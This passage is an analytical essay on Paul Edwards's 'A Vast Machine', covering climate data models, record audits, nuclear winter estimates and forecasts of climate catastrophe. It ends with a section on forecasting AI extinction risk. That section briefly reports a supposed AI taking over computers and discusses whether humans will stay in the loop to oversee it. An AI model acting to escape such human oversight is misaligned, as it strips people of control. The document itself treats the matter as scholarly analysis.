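The five authors had some support for their claim that models run hot, which a count of misleading statements does not test. In 2022 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues warned in *Nature* that some of the newest models warm too fast. The IPCC had already decided not to use a plain average of the newest models for the temperature projections in its 2021 report. But the problem was limited to some models, and climate scientists had found it themselves by checking models against observations and past climates.

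### What Edwards's argument proves

Edwards's reply to the demand for data instead of models has two premises and two conclusions:

1. Nobody can produce a global record without data models.
2. Simulation models contain observations, which limit how far they can stray from the real atmosphere.
3. It follows that "models versus data" is a false choice, because each contains the other.
4. It also follows that no model-free global record is coming, so anyone who waits for one will wait forever.

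This argument defeats the "sound science" standard. If policy may rest only on observations that don't depend on models, then no global temperature record qualifies, including any that showed no warming. The argument also removes the assumption that data must be right whenever they conflict with a model. In a review of Edwards, the blogger at ClimateSight recalls a school experiment in which faulty equipment, rather than any error in Newton's laws, gave an acceleration due to gravity of about 30 metres per second squared, three times the true value.

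The argument is much weaker against Nierenberg, who could accept all of it, including the reliance on models, and still prefer to wait for a longer record. A better reply is that his case for waiting itself came from a calculation of how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. Nobody can work out whether delay is safe without some model of what happens next.

Edwards's reply does not refute the Energy Department's authors. Two of them, John Christy and Roy Spencer, produce a satellite temperature record that depends heavily on data models, so their "data-driven" evidence is not free of models. They can admit this and still argue that the simulations fail the test, since a skeptic can consistently accept a corrected thermometer record and reject a simulation of the year 2100.

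The argument also does not show that any model is right, as Edwards accepts. He writes that there is "still a lot wrong with climate models" and that scientists may never solve many of the problems.

### His grounds for trust

Edwards's main reason for trusting the science is that many lines of evidence from partly or completely independent fields agree. For example, a mistake in how sailors measured sea temperature could put a false trend into the ocean record, but it could not explain why glaciers are shrinking.

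Edwards also relies on the constant re-examination of old records. He thinks that after so many revisions, the chance of a grossly different picture emerging, with no warming or no significant human role, is "vanishingly small". He adds that the infrastructure behind the knowledge is "too large, too old, and too well developed". This last reason is weak, because a large, old institution has had more chances to catch its mistakes but can also repeat one for a long time. A better test is whether people who would like to find an error have been able to look for one.

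Edwards's third ground is the IPCC, which he describes as bringing "controversy within consensus". He thinks its reports capture the full range of expert opinion because their authors have to deal with objections from experts and governments. After the IPCC's second assessment came out in 1996, however, the Global Climate Coalition, an energy industry lobby group, accused the panel of "scientific cleansing", claiming that authors had removed doubts from a chapter late in the process. Edwards and Schneider (1997) defended the panel in *The 1995 IPCC Report*, arguing that the authors had made the changes in response to reviewers.

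The IPCC appointed review editors for its next assessment. Dessler explains that they check that a chapter's authors have answered every comment, either by changing the text or by giving a valid scientific reason not to. He compares them to a journal editor, who is needed because authors are tempted to dismiss criticism that hurts.

The Energy Department's group had no such editor. Christy and colleagues started work in early April 2025 and had to deliver a draft by 28 May. Anonymous reviewers from the department and the national laboratories commented on it, and the department then asked for public comments. According to Bradley (2025), who supported the report, the department disbanded the group for legal reasons and left the authors to answer critics in their own time. In November 2026 Dessler wrote that one of the authors had told him a revised version existed. He said scientists would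 regard it as a sham unless the authors answered the criticism in the accepted way. Dessler is not neutral, since he calls the original report fossil-fuel propaganda, but journal editors require the same of all authors.

It is still an overstatement to say that the IPCC covers "the full range of expert opinion." Christy and colleagues chose topics that they thought recent assessments had played down or left out. Christy had been a lead author on the IPCC's 2001 report, so the panel did include at least one prominent critic, but his inclusion does not show that it gave his views the right weight.

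### The reviews

Reviewers liked the book. *The Economist* named it a book of the year for 2010. In *Science*, Richard Somerville admired Edwards for explaining the history of climate models without any mathematics. Noel Castree called the book a "tour de force" in *American Scientist*, and Ronald Doel wrote in *The American Historical Review* that it improved historians' understanding of how technological systems work. Danny Yee also reviewed it warmly, but he expected it to have little effect on most skeptics, unless they quoted it selectively.

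The most serious criticism came from Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science who has made similar arguments. In *Models all the way down* (Oreskes, 2011), she calls the book "a game-changer" and agrees that all climate data pass through models. But she objects that Edwards never asks what makes some data more reliable than others if all of them are modelled.

Oreskes's example is the ice core from Vostok in Antarctica. There are no thermometer readings from 400,000 years ago, so scientists measure the oxygen isotopes in old ice and use the known effect of temperature on those isotopes to work out how cold it was when the ice formed. This is a model, but only in a weak sense that applies to nearly all scientific data. Oreskes thinks the Vostok temperatures are more reliable than simulation models' projections of future temperature, and that many scientists would agree. By calling both "modelled",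 Edwards makes it harder to see the difference.

Oreskes also thinks Edwards's answer to skeptics backfires. When they object that the evidence comes "only" from models, he replies in effect that models are all anyone will get. Simulation models have a poor record in some other fields, and she mentions the then-recent financial crisis. A reader who remembers it could easily conclude that climate knowledge is insecure too. Oreskes considers that conclusion false, because the evidence for human-caused warming is very diverse and much of it meets traditional scientific standards. But she says Edwards leaves readers with "no firm sense" of why they should accept the scientists' conclusions.

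This is a little harsh, because Edwards's appeal to many independent lines of evidence is very close to Oreskes's own view. But he spends hundreds of pages on atmospheric models and the temperature record, which he shows to be thoroughly entangled, and much less on the independent evidence that is supposed to justify trust. The media theorist McKenzie Wark took the point about entanglement from the book. In The White Review's *Climate Science as Sensory Infrastructure*, Wark writes that climate scientists test a model by comparing it with another model, "a model of the data", a description that skeptics could easily use to support their case.

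Convergence also answers only half of Oreskes's question. It gives us a reason to believe a conclusion that many sources support, but it does not rank the sources, which we need when they disagree. We could start by asking how many assumptions lie between the instrument and the result, how much the result would change if they were wrong, and whether anyone can test them separately. The ice core relies on relatively few assumptions, but its temperatures can still be wrong. In the 1990s, scientists measured the heat still left in Greenland's ice from the last ice age and found that central Greenland had been far colder than the usual isotope conversion implied. This separate test allowed them to correct the conversion.

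The Vostok comparison sets evidence about the past against a projection of the future, so the two are not quite equivalent. Oreskes is right that the ice core evidence is more certain, but a government deciding how high to build a sea wall needs a projection of how fast the sea will rise this century, which the ice core can't provide.

The climate scientist Rasmus Benestad raised a narrower objection in Physics World's *Knowledge from a vast effort* (2010). He thinks Edwards picked up a bad habit from climate scientists, who call their models "physically consistent" without defining the phrase. In some models the water and energy budgets do not add up. Modellers can also get inconsistent results by choosing different sets of parameterizations, which Benestad considers merely statistical descriptions. He found it ironic that Edwards repeated the phrase, because Edwards explains so well elsewhere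 that models are not the real world. A model can be useful without being physically consistent, but calling it consistent is not evidence that it works.

### Audits and past projections

The best evidence on the thermometer records comes from people who distrusted them. In 2007 the blogger Anthony Watts, a former television weatherman, began sending volunteers to photograph American weather stations. They found many thermometers close to car parks, buildings and air-conditioning units, contrary to official guidance. Watts believed that bad sites had exaggerated the warming.

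In 2011 Souleymane Fall and colleagues, including Watts and Christy, published an analysis of the survey. It covered 1,007 of the 1,221 stations in the main US climate network and sorted them by site quality. Poor sites made the recorded daily minimum rise too fast and the daily maximum too slowly. These errors were about the same size, so the trend in average temperature was nearly identical at good and bad sites. The volunteers had found a real fault, but it cancelled out in the average, partly by luck. The result covers less than 2 per cent of the Earth's surface.

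Berkeley Earth tested the temperature record for land worldwide. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who doubted the existing records, started the project with money from several donors, including a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch. His team used about 36,000 stations to address the objection that earlier groups had picked unrepresentative ones. In 2013 Robert Rohde and colleagues reported that land had warmed by 0.90 ± 0.05°C between the 1950s and the 2000s. From 1880 on, their record was similar to the earlier ones. By then Muller had announced that he was a converted skeptic.

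In November 2009 someone released more than a thousand emails from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia in England, which compiles one of the main temperature records. Critics said the emails showed scientists manipulating data and keeping it from outsiders. Edwards had already written his book, but Myles Allen wrote in *Nature* that it anticipated many of the issues. Benestad defended climate scientists' long tradition of sharing data. An independent inquiry under Muir Russell, a former civil servant, concluded in 2010 that the scientists' honesty was not in doubt, but that they had repeatedly failed to be open enough. As a third check, the inquiry team downloaded public station data, wrote its own program in less than two days and got much the same temperature curve.

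These cases support Edwards's claim that outsiders can join the work of checking the record, and that mainstream scientists take up their significant results. In 2011 Edwards wrote that blogs such as Climate Audit held great potential for science, but also made it much harder for journalists and the public to tell experts from pretenders and "disinformation agents". The station survey, for example, led to a useful paper, but it also gave many blog readers the impression that the recorded warming came from air conditioners.

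Whether climate models can predict warming has to be tested separately from whether thermometers are accurate. The fairest test is to compare old projections with the temperatures that followed, because nobody could have tuned a model to temperatures that did not exist yet. In 2020 Hausfather and colleagues did this for 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007, and found that 10 matched the later warming within the margin of error.

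A projection can fail because the model's physics is wrong, so that it responds wrongly to greenhouse gases, or because its makers misjudged how much gas people would emit. To test the physics separately, the team compared projected and observed warming for a given change in the Earth's energy balance, and found 14 of the 17 projections consistent with observations. They found no sign that the models as a group had overestimated warming, which counts against the Energy Department authors' claim that models "generally" do so.

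This is good evidence, with some limits. The adjustment for emissions relies on an estimate of past changes in the energy balance, which comes partly from models. Several of the oldest projections came from much simpler models than the ones Edwards mainly writes about. The test also covers only the global average temperature, so it provides little evidence about how well models project, for example, rainfall in a particular country.

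A model can also get a total right for partly the wrong reasons. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues checked the sea-level projections in the IPCC's assessment of 1996. The middle projection was for almost 8 centimetres of rise over the next 30 years, and the sea rose about 9. But the projection had underestimated the contribution from melting ice sheets by about 2 centimetres. An error like that may matter much more over 100 years than over 30 if ice loss keeps accelerating.

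Warming has continued since the book came out. Edwards put it at about 0.75°C since 1900. In 2025 Piers Forster and colleagues put the average for 2015 to 2024 at 1.24°C above the average for 1850 to 1900. The different starting points don't explain the increase, because the first decade of the twentieth century was slightly cooler than the half-century before it. Starting there would, if anything, make the newer figure larger.

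Most of the difference is new warming, but the IPCC's 2021 report attributes about 0.1°C of the increase since its 2013 report to better methods and new data. The 2013 report had estimated the warming up to 2003–2012 at 0.78°C, with a range from 0.72 to 0.85. The revision was therefore a little larger than the earlier margin of error. The record still showed an upward trend, as Edwards expected, but scientists had been too confident about its precision.

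## Using the book's ideas to judge forecasts of global catastrophe

In his introduction, Edwards writes that "virtually any global thing you try to study" will raise the same problems of collecting data and making them global as climate does, and that anyone who studies it will need models. His example is an initiative that grew out of a 2002 summit on sustainable development and links monitoring systems for "practically everything on Earth". In his Rorotoko essay, he extends the point to earthquakes, world population and the global economy.

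*A Vast Machine* is not about artificial intelligence or human extinction, and its fourteenth chapter treats nuclear winter as one of several atmospheric issues from 1960 to 1992. Edwards took up the subject of extinction later, and others have drawn lessons from climate science for the study of other global risks.

Because the claim applies to every global forecast, it can't separate good ones from bad ones, which is Oreskes's objection again. Edwards never lists what makes a model trustworthy, but his history of climate science suggests five features:

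1. Tested physical theory. The laws of motion and energy still hold in a climate that nobody has seen.
2. A long record of observations. Systematic surface readings go back to the 1850s and good readings from higher up to the 1950s, so modellers can compare a simulated past with the real one.
3. Frequent forecasts that people can check. Weather and climate models have had the same underlying structure since about 1960, and weather forecasters find out every day how wrong they were.
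4. Many independent groups, which are unlikely to all make the same mistake.
5. A standing body, the IPCC, that compares the results and makes authors answer criticism.

Theory matters most when forecasting a catastrophe, because a catastrophe lies outside the observational record. Checking a model's daily forecasts against the weather tests how well it simulates the movement of air and moisture, but hardly tests how well it simulates an ice sheet melting over 300 years.

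### Nuclear winter

In 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the study in *Science* that made nuclear winter famous. They estimated how much would burn in a range of possible wars between the United States and the Soviet Union, how much sooty smoke the fires would produce, and how much of it would reach the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. Then they calculated how much the smoke would dim the sun. They found that many wars of several thousand megatons would lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. Even 100 megatons, dropped on large cities, could keep the land below freezing for months.

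Sagan (1983) concluded that governments had to cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size. In 1985, the US Defense Department agreed that the possible climate effects made it more important to prevent nuclear war, but saw no reason to relax deterrence (Scouras, Ice and Proper, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, 2024).

The 1983 climate model treated the atmosphere as a one-dimensional column of air, with no winds to carry warmth from the oceans to the land. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who later tutored Edwards, used a three-dimensional model and found much milder cooling, more like autumn than winter. Ross (2025) writes in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that the large follow-up studies of that decade softened the most extreme predictions of freezing but still found that a major war would be catastrophic for the climate.

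Research revived in 2007 with studies of a smaller war between India and Pakistan. In Stanford University's *Q&A with Paul N. Edwards*, from Donald Trump's first term, Edwards accepts the newer results and credits them to much-improved climate models. He says that 50 weapons could put 5 billion kilograms of smoke, soot and dust into the stratosphere and cool the planet by about 1.25°C, and that a war between the United States and Russia could cool it by as much as 7°C.

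But researchers estimate the amount of smoke separately and enter it into the climate model. Coupe (2019) simulated a war between the United States and Russia with a newer climate model and got results similar to those of a 2007 simulation with an older one. Both simulations started with 150 million tonnes of soot, so their agreement is good evidence of the effects of that much soot, but it doesn't help show that a war would produce that much.

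In simplified form, the estimate of soot is a product of five numbers:

soot in the stratosphere = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per tonne of fuel burned × share of the soot that rises high enough

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five numbers is typically wrong by a factor of two and the errors are unrelated. The product will typically be wrong by a factor of nearly five. If all five errors point the same way, it will be wrong by a factor of 32, and a perfect climate model would not reduce the error in either case.

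The US Congress requested the National Academies' review *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee described four possible conflicts, involving 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, but it did no modelling of its own and left out radioactive fallout. It found large gaps in what scientists know about fires. Past city fires may be a poor guide to fires in modern cities because building materials have changed. A blast can put out flames, or it can leave smouldering rubble that starts a larger fire. Another major unknown is how much of the soot rain would wash out of the air.

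The National Academies committee calls scientists' ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust". It thinks scientists understand much less about how countries would use the weapons, how fires would behave and how societies would respond. "Relatively" is fair, because the climate simulations also have gaps. For example, predictions of how the oceans would respond rely on a single model.

Researchers have had few chances to test the smoke estimates. In 1991 Sagan warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might reach the stratosphere and harm farming in South Asia, but the smoke stayed too low. Smoke from some large forest fires has reached the stratosphere since then, but a burning city differs from both a forest fire and an oil well fire.

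Nuclear winter research also has few independent groups. Ross writes that university and civilian government scientists have generally found severe effects, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons have tended to play them down, and that the weapons scientists do not collaborate with the others. Scouras and colleagues note that a Los Alamos study found negligible climate effects from a regional war, while most of the other new studies found global effects. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons has influenced their judgment. He may be right, but he clearly favours the other side, and we can't tell whose smoke estimate is wrong from who employs the scientists. It would help more if each side reran the other's fire calculations.

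The National Academies committee recommends something similar, a series of projects in which many groups run the same cases and compare results, as climate modellers do. These would show how much the models disagree, but they would not settle the question if every fire model relied on the same poor data about what there is to burn in a city. A United Nations panel is due to publish a study in 2027.

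### Catastrophic climate change

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in global average temperature if carbon dioxide doubles from its pre-industrial level. Edwards gives the IPCC's range at the time, 2 to 4.5°C. An American report of 1979 had estimated 3°C, give or take 1.5, so the range had barely changed in three decades. The IPCC's 2021 report narrowed it to 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C. The panel calls this range "likely", by which it means a chance of at least two in three. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, the chance that the true figure is above 4°C is at most about one in six.

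Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, so for a concentration C, a pre-industrial concentration C₀ and a sensitivity S:

eventual warming ≈ S × log₂(C / C₀)

Edwards wrote that carbon dioxide might triple or even quadruple before it declined. If doubling it brings 3°C of warming, tripling it brings about 4.8°C. That 1.8°C difference is slightly larger than the width of the IPCC's likely range for a doubling, so a forecast of disaster depends at least as much on how much people emit as on the physics.

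In *Is Climate Change Ungovernable?*, Edwards (2023) argues that climate change could threaten civilization within two or three centuries if climate sensitivity is at the high end of the IPCC's estimates and warming crosses tipping points. These are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system reorganizes, often abruptly or irreversibly. In that case, current pledges under the Paris Agreement would be too weak even if every country kept them. He also expects major emitters to reverse their climate policies, as some already had.

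Edwards (2024) went further in *Is Climate Change an Existential Risk?*, presented at Stanford in April 2024. He called civilization-threatening change "a genuine possibility within the coming century" and pointed to evidence that the climate has already passed some tipping points and that one may set off another. In the journal version, published that November, Edwards (2024) writes of potentially catastrophic outcomes within the next few decades. These claims are not quite the same, since an outcome can be catastrophic without threatening civilization, but his time horizon had shortened a good deal in 14 months.

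The journal version sorts the failures of climate policy into three kinds. In "incantatory ungovernance", governments announce a broad aim with no mechanism for reaching it. Edwards (2024) gave "net zero" as an example in an October seminar. "De-governance" covers policies that governments reverse or fail to enforce, and "anti-governance" includes denial and greenwashing. He concludes that the most effective climate policy is to change infrastructure, presumably because a new government can cancel a target much more easily than it can get rid of a working electricity grid.

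His prediction of reversals has held up. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement for the second time. The prediction was not difficult to make, since Trump had already withdrawn once, but people can check it.

Edwards's larger conclusion is less secure. He wrote in 2023 that "chances are high" that current governance will fail to prevent catastrophic climate change. But the case for catastrophe depends on high climate sensitivity, which the IPCC considers possible but not especially likely. The conclusion follows only if high sensitivity is much more likely than the panel thinks, or if moderate sensitivity would also bring catastrophe. At the October seminar he made the claim conditional, saying that if sensitivity is high, existing governance will fail to avoid warming of 3°C "or even much more".

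Edwards suggested in the Stanford talk that climate sensitivity may be considerably higher than recent IPCC estimates. In the book, though, he had praised the panel for capturing the full range of expert opinion. Beard and Kemp (2024), in *Existential Change*, give a reason to take his later view seriously. They cite text-mining studies which found that IPCC reports mention warming of 3°C and above less often than its likelihood and impact would justify. Among the causes they give are scientists' fear of looking alarmist and the panel's search for consensus, which tends to favor claims that everyone can accept. The procedures that make the IPCC reliable on the most likely outcomes may also make it unreliable on the worst ones. This is a reason for the panel to study extreme warming more, but it isn't direct evidence that sensitivity is high.

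Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025), in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, object to the concept of tipping points. One of the most feared is the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north. A recent review put its threshold between 1.4 and 8°C of warming, with low confidence. In at least some climate models, runs with identical greenhouse gas emissions can end with or without a collapse, so there may be no single threshold. The loss of an ice sheet is irreversible but not abrupt on a human timescale. Kopp and colleagues think using one label for such different processes hides more than it explains.

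They say that nobody knows the likelihood of many of these dangers, though they do not claim that the dangers are small, and they prefer to call them "unknown-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes. This fits Edwards's "genuine possibility" well enough but does not support "chances are high". They also point out that comparing models is inadequate when the models fail to represent the process in question. This seriously limits the fourth feature, for burning cities as much as for ocean currents.

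Beard and Kemp would reject the question in the title of Edwards's talk. They argue that there is no yes-or-no answer to whether climate change is an existential risk, because the outcome depends on the state of the world as it warms. Three degrees of warming might be manageable for rich, equal and cooperative societies but catastrophic for countries at war. They would ask instead how much climate change adds to the total risk in a given scenario. This seems a better question, but answering it requires forecasts of politics and technology as well as climate, and physics cannot provide the first two.

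### The Stanford course and AI

Edwards came to AI risk through teaching. In 2017 Stephen Luby, a Stanford epidemiologist, invited him to teach a course on how humanity might die out, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). They first taught it in spring 2019. They had expected 40 students and got almost 100, as Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* reports. The course covered nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. In the 2020 syllabus, *Preventing Human Extinction* (Edwards and Luby, 2020), Edwards has the lectures on nuclear war and the environment, and Luby has those on AI.

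The course led to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, which supports student research and holds a yearly conference. Luby and Edwards launched the initiative with more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had spent nearly half a billion dollars on training people to work on the dangers of AI. Both figures come from a 2023 Washington Post article, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted.

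In that article Edwards called AI-powered surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons "ultraserious". He was surprised that some students worried more about an AI that might destroy humanity. When asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to do that, he answered "Not happening", saying there were "too many humans in the loop" and would be for 20 or 30 years. He still considered climate change the bigger threat, though ChatGPT had persuaded him that there should be room to think about AI safety. In his 2023 paper he predicted that AI would probably amplify climate denial.

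"Not happening" is also a forecast, and it has no more theory or data behind it than the forecasts Edwards was rejecting. It also depends on companies and armies keeping humans in the loop, which they can stop doing whenever they think it will save money or win a war.

Forecasts that AI will wipe out humanity lack most of the support that climate models have. Researchers have no tested theory for calculating what a far more capable system would do, whereas physicists can calculate how much heat extra carbon dioxide traps. There is also no record of such a catastrophe, though the same is true of nuclear winter. Short-range forecasts are more promising because researchers can predict what AI systems will do next year, in tests or in ordinary use, and then check. But weather forecasts support climate models because the two share their basic equations. Likewise, an accurate prediction about next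 year's AI supports a forecast of extinction only if the same reasoning produced both.

Independence was also weak in 2023, at least in the part of the field the Post described. Open Philanthropy funded many of the student groups, fellowships and research projects, including Edwards's own initiative. Authors posted their work on shared online forums and revised it in response to comments. Edwards found the writing very readable but was concerned about the lack of expert review: "There's a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out." Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that others had neglected these risks partly because they seemed speculative. That is a reasonable explanation of why so much money came from one place, but it doesn't make the groups' conclusions more independent.

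AI has recently acquired something like the fifth feature. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, came out in January 2025, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI that August. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's 2023 proceedings, *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, had already included a paper called "The International Panel on Global Catastrophic Risks".

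Beard and Kemp warn that anyone who builds a body like the IPCC for another global risk should think carefully about the IPCC's consensus procedures. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line. The International AI Safety Report avoids part of this problem because the experts who write it have the final say over its text, but the drawback is that governments have not committed themselves to the findings. An assessment body can also only weigh existing evidence. The IPCC began with a century of temperature readings and several working climate models, while its AI counterparts have no comparable evidence about extinction.

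The missing features make forecasts of AI catastrophe unreliable. That doesn't mean the danger is small, but it affects which responses a forecast can justify. Beard and Kemp point out that the response to a speculative threat can do more harm than the threat, and give the example of governments using fear of widely available weapons of mass destruction to justify a mass surveillance state. A weak forecast is enough reason to test AI systems carefully before release, but not to adopt permanent emergency powers, which would require a much stronger one.
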